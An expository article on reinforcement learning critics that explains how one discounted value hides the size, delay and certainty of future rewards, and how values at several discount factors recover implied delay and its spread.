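# The ambiguity of magnitude and delay in a single discounted value

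## What does a critic's value measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program, or agent, repeatedly observes its situation (the state), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so most such systems also learn to predict future rewards. The critic is the part of the agent that makes this prediction. For any state, it outputs one number, the value, which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent keeps to its policy.

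Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual division of labour as "the critic evaluates, and the actor improves", where the actor is the policy. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, contrast PPO and TD3, which use a critic only to train a separate policy, with DQN, which chooses actions directly from its estimated values. *Disentangling Dynamics and Returns* (2019) uses "critic" only for a function that values a state together with a first action. This difference in usage matters little, because averaging those action values over the policy's choices gives the value of the state.

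Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone in a grid world that can fly up or down. The first move earns nothing on either route. On the lower route, the drone then collects a coin worth 1 point on each of the next four moves. On the upper route, it collects nothing until the fifth move, when it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points. Both routes yield 4 points in total, but the drone's value is 3.52 for going down and 3.26 for going up, entirely because of discounting.

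### The discounted value and the expected reward stream

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The drone's γ is 0.95. Call the present step 0, and let R_t be the reward at step t. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] = E[Σ γ^t R_t]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance can affect, including the policy's own random choices. The chest has a magnitude of 4, meaning its size on the day the drone collects it. It arrives at step 4 and contributes 0.95⁴ × 4, or 3.26. The four coins contribute 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81.

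The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which mathematicians call linearity of expectation. Applied here, it lets the E move inside:

V(s) = Σ γ^t E[R_t] = Σ γ^t m_t

The quantity m_t is the average reward at step t, and the sequence m₀, m₁, m₂, … is the expected reward stream. Towers and colleagues prove the identity by separating the first reward from the sum, then the second, and so on. The infinite sum is finite when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) write the same formula for any outcome an engineer might want to count, including reward.

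Linearity of expectation holds even when the rewards depend on one another. Suppose a faulty gripper that misses the second coin always misses the third as well. The value is the same as if the two misses were unrelated, provided the miss rate for each coin is the same in both cases. The future affects V only through the average reward at each step.

The expected reward stream depends on the policy as well as the state. Suppose the drone tosses a fair coin at the start and flies up or down accordingly. Its expected reward is 0 at step 0, 0.5 at each of steps 1, 2 and 3, and 2.5 at step 4, which gives a value of 3.39. The grid is unchanged, but this stream differs from that of a drone that always flies down. Because the stream lists averages, it need not match the rewards of any single flight. For example, the drone never receives 2.5 points at step 4, since its last move always brings either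 1 point or 4.

### How a critic learns its value

A critic could learn by the Monte Carlo method, which means waiting for each flight to end, adding up the discounted rewards and averaging the totals over many flights. Most critics rely at least partly on temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton (1988) introduced as a general method of prediction. A TD method corrects a prediction one step after making it, using the next prediction in place of the actual outcome, which conventional methods wait for.

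After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the critic computes the TD error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and shifts V(s) by a small fraction of δ. The error compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, in which a real reward has replaced one step of guesswork. When the errors average out to zero in every state, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

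Suppose a drone always flies up, and its critic starts with every value at 0 and corrects a tenth of each error. On the first flight, only the last move produces an error, of 4, so the value of the state just before the chest rises to 0.4. On the second flight, the state before that one has a target of 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38, so its value rises to 0.038. Each flight extends the chest's effect back by one more state, with a 5 per cent discount at each step. After enough flights, the five values along the route settle at 3.26, 3.43, 3.61, 3.80 and 4.

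That repeated loss is where exponential discounting comes from. Substituting the Bellman equation into itself gives

V(s) = m₀ + γE[V(s′)] = m₀ + γm₁ + γ²E[V(s″)] = m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ + …

and a reward t steps away passes through t multiplications by γ. The argument also runs in reverse. A critic that stores one number per state can relate neighbouring states by a single fixed multiplier only if each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

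Other ways of discounting break this rule. People and animals often behave as if a reward t steps away were worth 1/(1 + kt) of its size, which is called hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the first step of delay removes half the reward, and the second removes only a third of what is left. Because the proportion lost changes with each step, no single multiplier can relate the value of one state to the value of the state before it. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the central obstacle to non-exponential discounting, because most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation.

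A trained critic estimates V, and the estimate can be wrong. A TD critic's estimates are especially likely to be wrong early in training, because it learns from its own predictions, which are still inaccurate. The definitions above describe what an ideal critic's value would measure. How close a real critic comes to that value is a separate question.

### Discounting as a chance of being stopped

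So far γ has determined how quickly rewards lose worth with delay, rather like an interest rate. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the equivalent interest rate as (1 − γ)/γ per step, which is about 5.3 per cent for the drone. γ can also be interpreted to mean that a late reward keeps its full worth, but the agent may not be around to collect it.

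V(s) is also the average total reward of an agent that counts every reward in full but may be stopped permanently by an outside event. After each step, this happens with probability 1 − γ, regardless of the agent's actions or state. The agent is still running at step t with probability γ^t, so its average reward at that step is γ^t m_t, which gives an average total of Σ γ^t m_t. The drone's 3.26 for the upper route is therefore also the average score of a drone that counts the chest's 4 points in full but has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down after each step. Such a drone reaches the chest on 81 per cent of its flights.

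Fedus and colleagues state this as an equality between two value functions for every policy, state and first action. Only the averages are equal, however: on the upper route, the discounted total is 3.26 on every flight, while the drone that may break down collects either 4 points or none.

Reading γ as a survival probability requires the chance of stopping to be the same in every state and for every action. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* points out that a constant γ may describe an environment badly if the danger depends on where the agent is or what it does. If a storm on the upper route brings down one in ten drones before they reach the chest, the loss belongs in the expected reward stream, so m₄ falls from 4 to 3.6. Discounting then reduces the value to 2.93. The m_t already include the environment's real dangers, so the breakdowns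 that stand in for γ are an additional and usually imaginary hazard.

Discounting with a single γ treats the hazard rate as known as well as constant. Fedus and colleagues, building on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, show that an agent unsure of its hazard rate should average the survival curve over the possible rates, and that the averaged curve is no longer exponential. For one natural distribution of rates, it is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt).

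Some fields measure that risk. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare discounting across disciplines and note that evolutionary biologists derive an organism's discount rate from its mortality and the growth of its population. They observe that in reinforcement learning, engineers mostly choose γ for computational convenience. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds it unsatisfactory to justify discounting merely as a way to keep infinite sums finite, and prefers the survival reading because it ties γ to something an engineer can estimate. Its example is a process that takes a decision every hour and has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998.

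### How far ahead a value reaches

The survival reading is also the easiest way to interpret the size of γ. An agent that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step runs for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a system that acts every tenth of a second. With γ = 0.95, its horizon is about 20 steps, or 2 seconds. At the same rate, γ values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to 1 second, 10 seconds and 100 seconds.

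| γ | Average lifetime in steps | Delay that halves a reward | Delay that leaves 1% | 100 points after 10 steps | 100 points after 100 steps | 100 points after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 steps | 44 steps | 34.9 | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 steps | 458 steps | 90.4 | 36.6 | 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 steps | 4,603 steps | 99.0 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

A small change in the discount factor γ can greatly change how much distant rewards count. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 is a change of less than 1 per cent, but it multiplies the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), by ten, from 100 steps to 1,000. A reward 100 steps away shrinks to almost nothing when γ is 0.9 but keeps about 90 per cent of its size when γ is 0.999.

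Rewards more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away, a distance engineers often call the horizon, still count toward the value. A reward at that delay keeps a little over a third of its size, and a big enough reward well beyond it can outweigh everything nearer. The far future's contribution is limited only if the rewards themselves are limited. For rewards between −1 and 1, Ruggeri and colleagues give a bound of γ^H/(1 − γ) on how much everything from step H onward can add or subtract. With γ = 0.99, rewards from step 458 onward can shift the value by at most about 1 point, on a scale from −100 to 100.

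All of these calculations start with the reward stream and produce the value. Someone trying to understand a trained agent usually has to work backwards, because the critic outputs only the value. Towers and colleagues point out that the stream cannot be recovered from it. The drone's two values, 3.52 and 3.26, look nearly equivalent, and they don't show that one comes from four small early rewards and the other from a single large late one. Ruggeri and colleagues see this loss of timing information as a core problem in explaining what such agents do.

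An observer who knows that a critic's value V is 3.26 and that γ is 0.95 has one equation with an unknown for every future step. The value might reflect a small reward soon, a large reward much later, or a small chance of an even larger one. How much can the observer infer from V alone about the size, delay and certainty of future rewards? How much more could they infer if they also had the critic's value for the same state at another discount factor?

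## Which different futures receive the same value?

If the treasure chest in the drone's grid world held 4.33 points instead of 4, both routes would have a value of 3.52. Ties like this are easy to construct. The examples below use γ = 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple, and most have a value of 0.81.

### Size against delay

A sure reward of 1 at step 2 is worth 0.9² × 1, or 0.81. A sure reward of 2.323 at step 10 is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 2.323, which is also 0.81. In general, a single sure reward of size r at step t has the value V whenever

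r = V/γ^t

For a fixed V, this equation gives a curve of equal value. With V = 0.81, the curve starts at an immediate reward of 0.81 and rises by about 11 per cent a step, so the reward must double about every 6.6 steps to keep the same value. It reaches 6.66 at step 20, 157 at step 50 and about 30,500 at step 100. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the curve much flatter. At γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 needs to be only 2.21 to have the same value.

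The same curve appears in economics. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a general rule that an agent should wait to collect a growing reward as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, which for a critic is −ln γ. A reward that follows the equal-value curve grows at exactly the discount rate, so the agent has no reason to prefer one collection date to another. One of their examples is Hotelling's rule, under which the profit on each unit of a non-renewable resource rises at the discount rate in market equilibrium, so owners gain nothing by selling earlier or later.

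Slower growth in rewards looks the same from the outside as faster discounting. For example, someone who seems impatient for food may expect it to spoil. The ambiguity is harder to resolve for people than for critics, because a psychologist has to estimate a person's discount rate, while an engineer can look up a critic's γ.

### Chance, streams and penalties

An immediate 81 per cent chance of a reward of 1 is also worth 0.81, as is a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 100 at step 2. If p is the probability that the reward comes, any combination with p × r × γ^t = 0.81 has the same value. One more step of delay lowers the value exactly as much as reducing p by a tenth of its current level.

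In goal-reaching tasks, the agent typically receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. If γ is interpreted as the probability of surviving each step, the value is the probability of reaching the goal before being stopped, as Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues note in *GTRL* (2026). A distant goal and an unreliable route both lower this probability, so a low value can result from either or both.

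The reward can be spread over several steps. A reward of 0.081 at every step, forever, is worth 0.081/(1 − 0.9) = 0.81. Two rewards, 0.45 at step 1 and 0.5 at step 2, are also worth 0.81. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, by Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), deals with a case where the number of rewards matters. During training, a planner gives the agent a series of intermediate goals on the way to a final one, and the agent earns a reward for each. The value of the whole plan is the sum of one value per goal. The paper's critic takes a single goal as input, so it can output each term of the sum. An ordinary critic outputs only the total, which does not show how many terms went into it.

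Penalties add another kind of tie, because they can cancel rewards. A reward of 1.71 now, followed by a penalty of 1 at the next step, is worth 0.81. A value of zero could mean that the critic predicts no rewards or penalties, or that it predicts a reward of 0.9 now and a penalty of 1 at the next step. An observer looking for signs that an agent expects harm could therefore miss them in a state with an unremarkable value.

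### Random delay

Suppose a reward of 1 is certain to arrive, at either step 1 or step 19 with equal probability. Its value is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9¹⁹, or 0.518. A reward of 1 with a fixed delay of about 6.25 steps has the same value. The average delay, however, is 10 steps, and a reward of 1 that always arrives at step 10 is worth only 0.349.

The difference comes from the shape of γ^t, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Moving the reward from step 10 to step 1 adds 0.551 to its value, while moving it from step 10 to step 19 subtracts only 0.214. If the two moves are equally likely, the value therefore rises by 0.169 on average. A curve of this shape is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average input. For γ^t, the two are equal only if the delay does not vary.

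Most of the value comes from the early date. In the example, step 1 contributes 0.45 of the 0.518. Postponing the late date from step 19 to step 1,000 would raise the average delay to about 500 steps, but the value would fall only to 0.45, the same as for a fixed delay of 7.6 steps.

The effect is weaker when γ is close to 1. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, an agent has a single action, which takes it to one of two places with equal chance. One is a step from the goal and the other is at the far end of a ten-step corridor, so the whole trip takes either 2 steps or 11, with an average of 6.5. At γ = 0.99 the value is 0.938, which corresponds to a fixed delay of 6.4 steps. At γ = 0.9, the corresponding fixed delay would be 5.5 steps. When the delay varies little, the corresponding fixed delay is shorter than the average by roughly half the variance of the delay multiplied by −ln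 γ.

Because of this convexity, an agent that maximises V will favour a random date over a fixed date equal to its average. Economists call such gambles time lotteries, and *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) describes the preference for them as a well-known consequence of standard discounting. People do not show this preference consistently. In an experiment described in that paper, participants made five choices between time lotteries; 2.9 per cent always took the riskier option, 12.4 per cent always took the safer one, and the rest mixed the two. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) accounts for some of the caution with a discount curve that is concave at short delays, where a random date is therefore worth less than a fixed date equal to its average. The curve for a critic with a fixed γ is convex even at short delays, so its values favour timing risk in a way its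 designers may not have intended.

### Watching the value through an episode

Following the value from step to step does not reveal the delay while the agent waits for a sure payoff. During the wait, the agent receives no reward and no new information, so the Bellman equation reduces to V(s) = γV(s′), and the next value is V(s)/γ. At γ = 0.9, the value rises by about 11 per cent at every step, whether the payoff is two steps away or two hundred.

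For a reward of 1 at step 2, the critic outputs 0.81, 0.90 and 1. For a reward of 2.323 at step 10, it outputs 0.81, 0.90, 1, 1.11 and so on, up to 2.323. The first three values are identical, so an observer cannot tell the two cases apart until a reward does or does not arrive at step 2. A 50 per cent chance of 4.646 at step 10 produces the same rising values as the certain 2.323 if the outcome is decided only at the last moment.

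When nothing in the future is random, the value at step n is

V_n = (V₀ − r₀ − γr₁ − … − γ^(n−1) r_(n−1))/γ^n

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards received so far. Anyone who knows the first value and has kept a record of the rewards can calculate every later value without consulting the critic. The endless stream of 0.081, for instance, keeps the value at 0.81, because each payment removes exactly what the next step of waiting restores. The later values add nothing to what the observer already knows.

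Uncertain futures differ from certain ones because the agent can learn more before the reward arrives. Suppose the reward comes at either step 1 or step 19, and the agent's first move settles which. The value starts at 0.518, then changes to 1 if the date is early or 0.150 if it is late. The TD error for that move is +0.382 or −0.382, whereas it is zero throughout the wait for a sure payoff. If the date is late, the value then rises by 11 per cent a step, as it does for a sure payoff.

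Such a jump shows that the first value was an average over more than one possible future, but not how those futures differed. The value would make the same jump if the reward were sure to come at step 1 but the first move determined whether its size was 1 or 0.150.

Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, show exactly how jumps relate to risk. Their theorem implies that, when a critic's values are correct, the variance of the discounted total equals the expected sum of all future squared TD errors, each multiplied by γ² for every step of delay. The example has only one jump, of size 0.382, and its square, 0.146, is the variance of a total that is either 0.9 or 0.135.

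The theorem can also be used to measure risk. If a second TD learner uses the first one's squared errors as its rewards and discounts them by γ², its value estimates the variance. Sherstan and colleagues compared this with an older method, which estimates the average squared total and subtracts the square of the average total. On a four-state chain, when the value was learned faster than the risk estimates, the older method's estimate first dropped well below zero, which is impossible for a variance. The direct estimate approached the correct variance smoothly.

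Someone without such a second learner has to watch many episodes, because each episode contains only one draw of the jumps. The critic must also have finished learning, because its mistakes produce TD errors too.

### Rewards of known size

The ambiguity disappears if the observer already knows that a single reward of 1 will certainly come on a fixed date. The value is then γ^t, and the delay is

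t = ln V/ln γ

Suppose the only reward in a goal-reaching task is 1, received on arrival. If the same action in the same state always has the same result and the agent is sure to arrive, a value of 0.81 at γ = 0.9 can only mean a delay of 2 steps.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, base a training method on this equivalence between values and distances. Since delays along a route add up, the values of its parts multiply. If a waypoint is 2 steps away (a value of 0.81) and a goal is 4 steps beyond it (a value of 0.656 from the waypoint), the goal is 6 steps away and has a value of 0.81 × 0.656 = 0.531. The method repeatedly halves a recorded route until only single steps remain, each with a value of γ, and then learns the values of longer stretches by multiplying the values of their parts. It also combines pieces of different recordings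 to find routes shorter than the recorded ones. In a large simulated maze, the distances computed from the learned values were close to the shortest possible.

Even under these conditions, long delays are hard to infer from a real critic's values. Serris and colleagues point out that for rewards far in the future, differences in value become small relative to the critic's errors. At γ = 0.9, if the true delay is 2 steps, an error of up to 0.01 in either direction gives estimates between 1.9 and 2.1 steps. If the true delay is 40 steps, the value is only 0.015, and the same error gives estimates between 35 and 51 steps.

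When the delay is random, the formula no longer gives the delay, but an observer can still set some limits. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the reward is 1 and the value is 0.81. If the reward is certain to come, the average delay is at least 2 steps, by Jensen's inequality, and has no upper limit. If the reward might never come, the probability that it does is at least 81 per cent, and the probability that it comes within ten steps is at least 72 per cent.

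The formula can be misleading, as an example from Bohlinger and Peters (2026), *ChronoSRL*, shows. Two actions each take exactly 200 steps to reach a goal when they succeed, but one succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. With γ = 0.999, and with failures counted as arrivals after 1,000 steps, their values are 0.77 and 0.41. The formula would convert these values into delays of 257 and 884 steps, though neither action ever takes either time. By contrast, a distance learned only from successful attempts would be the same for both actions, hiding the difference in reliability. Bohlinger and Peters therefore also train their critic to predict the probability of arriving at each future step.

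Chance can also make the value itself wrong if the training method assumes that outcomes are deterministic. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the multiplication rule, when it always picks the best available waypoint, treats every lucky transition in the data as one the agent could choose to repeat. In their example of a trip that takes either 2 or 11 steps, the rule produces 0.980, the value of a 2-step trip, instead of the correct 0.938. More data does not correct the error. They address this by adding ordinary one-step TD targets, which average over the possible outcomes.

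*Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a distance that obeys the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random, so a detour through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct route. The distance compares the discounted probability of being at the goal when the agent starts from its current state with the same probability when it starts at the goal. If the arrival time is fixed and the agent can stay at the goal, the distance is proportional to the number of steps. In other cases it is still a valid distance, but it no longer measures delay alone, because a less likely arrival increases it just as a later one does.

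Akella (2023), in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, argues against using a single number. If there is any chance of never reaching the goal, the expected number of steps is infinite, and the action most likely to reach the goal may not be the one that gets there fastest when it succeeds. Akella's critic instead estimates the probability of being at the goal after each possible number of steps. With a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, each probability equals the expected reward at that step.

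At γ = 1, delay does not affect the value. The equal-value curve is flat, and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1 whether it comes at step 2 or step 2,000. *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) states that in an undiscounted goal-reaching task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the value under the best policy is the probability of reaching the goal. A value of 0.81 would then mean an 81 per cent chance of success, however long it takes. Akella found that maximising the likelihood of arrival gave agents little incentive to arrive sooner.

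If the arrival time is fixed, the undiscounted value would give the chance of receiving the reward, which the discounted value combines with the delay. Animals may be able to compare values with different discounts, since Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates.

With only one discount factor, the following futures all have the same value as a sure reward of 1 at step 2. The figures are rounded and assume γ = 0.9, so V = 0.81.

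| Hidden expectation | Another future worth 0.81 | When an observer of the rewards could tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A 1% chance of 100 at step 2 | Step 2 |
| Delay | A sure 2.323 at step 10 | Step 2, when no reward arrives |
| Certainty | An 81% chance of 1 now | Now, if the reward arrives; otherwise step 2 |
| Variability of the delay | A sure 1, either now (71%) or at step 10 (29%) | Now, if the reward arrives; otherwise step 2 |
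| Spread in time | 0.081 at every step, forever | Now, when the first payment arrives |
| Number of rewards | 0.45 at step 1 and 0.5 at step 2 | Step 1, when the first payment arrives |

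## What does a second discount factor settle?

A sure reward of 1 at step 2 and a sure reward of 2.323 at step 10 are both worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9. Suppose a second critic learns from the same rewards under the same policy, but with γ = 0.99. Its values for the two rewards are 0.980 and 2.101. At this discount factor, ten steps of delay reduce a reward's value by less than a tenth, so the larger reward is worth more than twice as much.

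One network can supply both values through separate value heads, which are outputs that each estimate the value at one discount factor. Fedus and colleagues, for example, train a network to estimate values at many discount factors. A multi-discount readout is a set of values for the same state, under the same policy, at two or more discount factors.

### A single reward

If one reward of size r arrives at step t, value heads with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ output

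V₁ = r γ₁^t and V₂ = r γ₂^t

Dividing the first by the second removes r:

V₁/V₂ = (γ₁/γ₂)^t

Taking logarithms then gives the implied delay:

t = ln(V₁/V₂) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

With t known, the size is r = V₁/γ₁^t.

In the example, γ₁/γ₂ is 0.9/0.99, or 0.909. The first future has a value ratio of 0.81/0.980 = 0.826, which is 0.909², so the delay is 2 steps and the size is 0.81/0.9² = 1. The second has a ratio of 0.81/2.101 = 0.386, which is 0.909¹⁰, so the delay is 10 steps and the size is 0.81/0.9¹⁰ = 2.323.

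For a single reward of size r at delay t, ln V = ln r + t ln γ. Plotted against ln γ, ln V is a straight line whose slope is t and whose height at γ = 1 is ln r. The value at one discount factor gives only one point, and lines of every slope pass through it. With the value at a second discount factor, there are two points, which determine the line and therefore both r and t.

The ratio also cancels any other factor that multiplies both values equally. Measuring rewards in different units therefore changes r but not t. A probability also scales both values equally, so a 1 per cent chance of 100 at step 2 produces the same two values as a certain reward of 1 at the same step.

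The effect of incomplete learning can cancel in this way too. After two flights, the drone's critic from the earlier example, with γ = 0.95, gives the state one step before the move that collects the chest a value of 0.038 instead of the correct 3.80. A head with γ = 0.99 and the same training would give it 0.0396. The ratio of the two values is 0.95/0.99, so the implied delay is already the correct 1 step, although the implied size is 0.04 instead of 4. Masset and colleagues prove a general version of this for positive rewards that always arrive at the same steps, provided the heads start from similar values and learn at similar rates.

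Subtracting the values is less informative than dividing them. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) trains a learner on the difference W = V₂ − V₁, where γ₂ is the larger discount factor. The difference obeys its own version of the Bellman equation:

W(s) = E[(γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′)]

The shorter-horizon value of the next state thus acts as a reward. With γ values of 0.9 and 0.99, an immediate reward contributes nothing to W. A reward at step 2 contributes 17 per cent of its size, one at step 25 about 71 per cent, and one at step 500 less than 1 per cent. A large W therefore suggests rewards at intermediate delays, but it still doesn't separate a reward's size from its delay. A W of 0.170 could come from a reward of 1 at step 2 or a reward of 0.241 at step 25.

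### Several rewards

When a state leads to several rewards, the formula still produces a delay, but there may be no reward at that step. To see what the number means, consider the slope of ln V against ln γ for any expected reward stream:

D(γ) = d ln V / d ln γ = Σ t × (γ^t m_t / V)

The fraction in brackets is the share of the value that comes from step t. The shares add up to 1, so D is the average delay, with each step weighted by its share. For the drone's four coins at γ = 0.95, the shares are 27, 26, 24 and 23 per cent, and D is 2.44 steps, slightly below the unweighted average of 2.5.

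In finance, D is the Macaulay duration of a bond, which is the average time until its payments, weighted by their present values. Macaulay introduced it in *Some Theoretical Problems Suggested by the Movements of Interest Rates* (1938). The economist John Hicks arrived at the same quantity in 1939. He defined it as the elasticity of a stream's capital value with respect to the discount ratio, and also called it the average period.

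Both descriptions refer to the same number, D. As an elasticity, D is the percentage by which the value rises when γ rises by 1 per cent. For a single reward at step 10, the rise is about 10 per cent. *Asset Values, Interest-Rate Changes, and Duration* (2009) criticises the usual justifications of the elasticity property for relying on special cases, such as a discount rate that is the same for all future dates. That assumption is restrictive for bonds, because markets set different rates for different maturities. A value head satisfies the assumption by definition, because it applies one γ to every step.

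The implied delay is the slope of the line between two points on the curve, so it equals the uniform average of D over ln γ between the two discount factors. For the coins, D rises from 2.44 at γ = 0.95 to 2.49 at γ = 0.99, and the implied delay is 2.46. The implied size is almost exactly 4, the coins' total. A chest of 4.33 points ties with the coins at γ = 0.95 but has an implied delay of exactly 4 steps, so the second discount factor distinguishes the drone's two routes.

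The average can be misleading when rewards are far apart. For a reward of 1 that comes at step 1 or step 19 with equal probability, D is 3.3 steps at γ = 0.9 and 9.2 at γ = 0.99. The two values, 0.518 and 0.908, imply a delay of 5.9 steps and a size of 0.96. An observer who took the formula literally would expect a reward around step 6, but the reward comes only at step 1 or step 19.

Each future in the table below is worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9. The last two columns give the single reward that would match the future's values at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

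| Future | Value at γ = 0.99 | Implied delay in steps | Implied size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 at step 2 | 0.980 | 2 | 1 |
| A 1% chance of 100 at step 2 | 0.980 | 2 | 1 |
| A sure 2.323 at step 10 | 2.101 | 10 | 2.323 |
| An 81% chance of 1 now | 0.810 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 at step 1 and 0.5 at step 2 | 0.936 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| A sure 1, either now (71%) or at step 10 (29%) | 0.972 | 1.9 | 0.99 |
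| 0.081 at every step, forever | 8.100 | 24.2 | 10.3 |
| 1.71 now, then a penalty of 1 at step 1 | 0.720 | −1.2 | 0.71 |

The second value separates most of these futures, but the certain reward of 1 at step 2 and the reward that comes either now or at step 10 remain close, at 0.980 and 0.972. The endless stream has no single delay, so the delay its two values imply depends on which discount factors the engineer chooses. With γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, the implied delay would be 254 steps instead of 24.

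If no step has a negative expected reward, the implied delay lies between the first and last steps at which the agent expects a reward. An implied delay of 5.9 then means that the agent expects some reward at step 5 or earlier and some at step 6 or later. The implied size is also at most the undiscounted total of the stream, because D can only rise with γ in such a stream, and so the straight line, extended to γ = 1, is at or below the true curve there.

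A negative implied delay, as in the last row, proves that the agent expects a penalty at some step. Raising γ increases the weight of every later reward, so a positive value can fall only if a later penalty outweighs those gains.

### A third value

Three heads with different discount factors give two implied delays, one for each pair of neighbouring discount factors. For a single reward, the two delays are equal because the graph of log value against log discount factor is a straight line. If rewards are spread over several steps and none is negative in expectation, the graph curves upwards, and the pair with the larger discount factors gives the longer implied delay.

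The curvature measures the spread. Differentiating D with respect to ln γ gives the variance of the delay, with each step again weighted by its share of the value:

dD / d ln γ = Σ (t − D)² × (γ^t m_t / V)

With no negative m_t, this sum cannot be negative. It is zero only if every expected reward falls on the same step.

Suppose the third head has γ = 0.95. Its value for the reward that comes at step 1 or step 19 is 0.664. The implied delay is 4.6 steps between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, and 7.6 steps between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. A single reward of 0.96 at step 5.9 would give an implied delay of 5.9 steps for both intervals. The midpoints of the intervals are 0.0477 apart on the ln γ scale, so the variance of the delay is roughly (7.6 − 4.6)/0.0477, or 63. This gives a standard deviation of 7.9 steps, close to the exact weighted figure of 8.1 at γ = 0.95.

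The estimate is lower than the date's actual standard deviation of 9 steps, again because discounting gives the late date less weight. The spread also does not show whether there is one reward with an uncertain date or two smaller rewards with certain dates. A sure 0.5 at step 1 and a sure 0.5 at step 19 produce the same three values as the single reward.

### Streams that tie at two discount factors

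Two different streams can have the same value at both of an observer's discount factors. Compare these futures:

- a reward of 0.45 now and a reward of 1 at step 2
- a lone reward of 1.4 at step 1

Suppose one future contains a reward of 0.45 now and a reward of 1 in two steps, while a second contains only a reward of 1.4 in one step. At γ = 0.9, the first is worth 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26 and the second is worth 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26. At γ = 0.5, both are worth 0.70. If we assume a single reward, these two values imply a size of exactly 1.4 and a delay of 1 step, so we cannot tell from them that the first future contains two rewards. Adding a head with γ = 0.99 separates the futures, with values of 1.430 and 1.386.

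The difference between the two values shows why they tie only twice:

0.45 − 1.4γ + γ² = (γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.9)

This is zero only at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In general, subtracting one stream's discounted value from another's gives a polynomial in γ, and the two streams have the same discounted value wherever that polynomial is zero.

Descartes' rule of signs limits how many positive values of γ can produce such a tie. The number of such values is at most the number of sign changes in the sequence of step-by-step differences between the streams, ignoring zeros. In the example, the differences are +0.45, −1.4 and +1. The sign changes twice, so there are at most two ties.

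If two futures each hold a single positive reward, at different steps, the difference between their discounted values has one positive and one negative term. The sign changes once, so the futures tie at no more than one discount factor. For example, a reward of 1 at step 2 and a reward of 2.323 at step 10 tie at γ = 0.9 and at no other γ. Rewards of different sizes at the same step never tie. Two heads are therefore enough to tell such futures apart if an observer knows that the future holds a single reward.

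The rule applies even when delays are not whole numbers, which matters because implied delays often aren't. *Historical account and ultra-simple proofs of Descartes's rule of signs* (2013) credits Laguerre with extending the rule beyond ordinary polynomials in 1883. Anari (2026), in *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials*, gives a short proof for arbitrary real exponents:

1. Divide the difference by its lowest power of γ. This leaves the positive zeros unchanged and turns the first term into a constant.
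2. Differentiate. The constant disappears, leaving one term fewer.
3. By Rolle's theorem, a smooth curve has a point of zero slope between any two of its zeros. The original can therefore have at most one more zero than its derivative.
4. If the first two terms have the same sign, the curve starts by moving away from zero and must turn back before it can reach zero. That turn gives the derivative an additional zero, so the original has no more zeros than the derivative.

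Restoring the terms one by one thus allows an additional zero only when the sign changes.

The rule also shows that adding a third head is always enough to distinguish a lone positive reward from any other stream without expected penalties. Subtracting the lone reward from the other stream leaves at most one negative term, and therefore at most two sign changes, however many rewards the stream contains.

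### A cost followed by a reward

Expected penalties can put the implied delay far outside the period in which anything happens. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 now and a reward of 2 at step 5. The value is −1 + 2 × 0.9⁵ = 0.181 at γ = 0.9 and 0.902 at γ = 0.99. Together, these values imply a single reward of size 1.07 about 17 steps away, though nothing happens after step 5.

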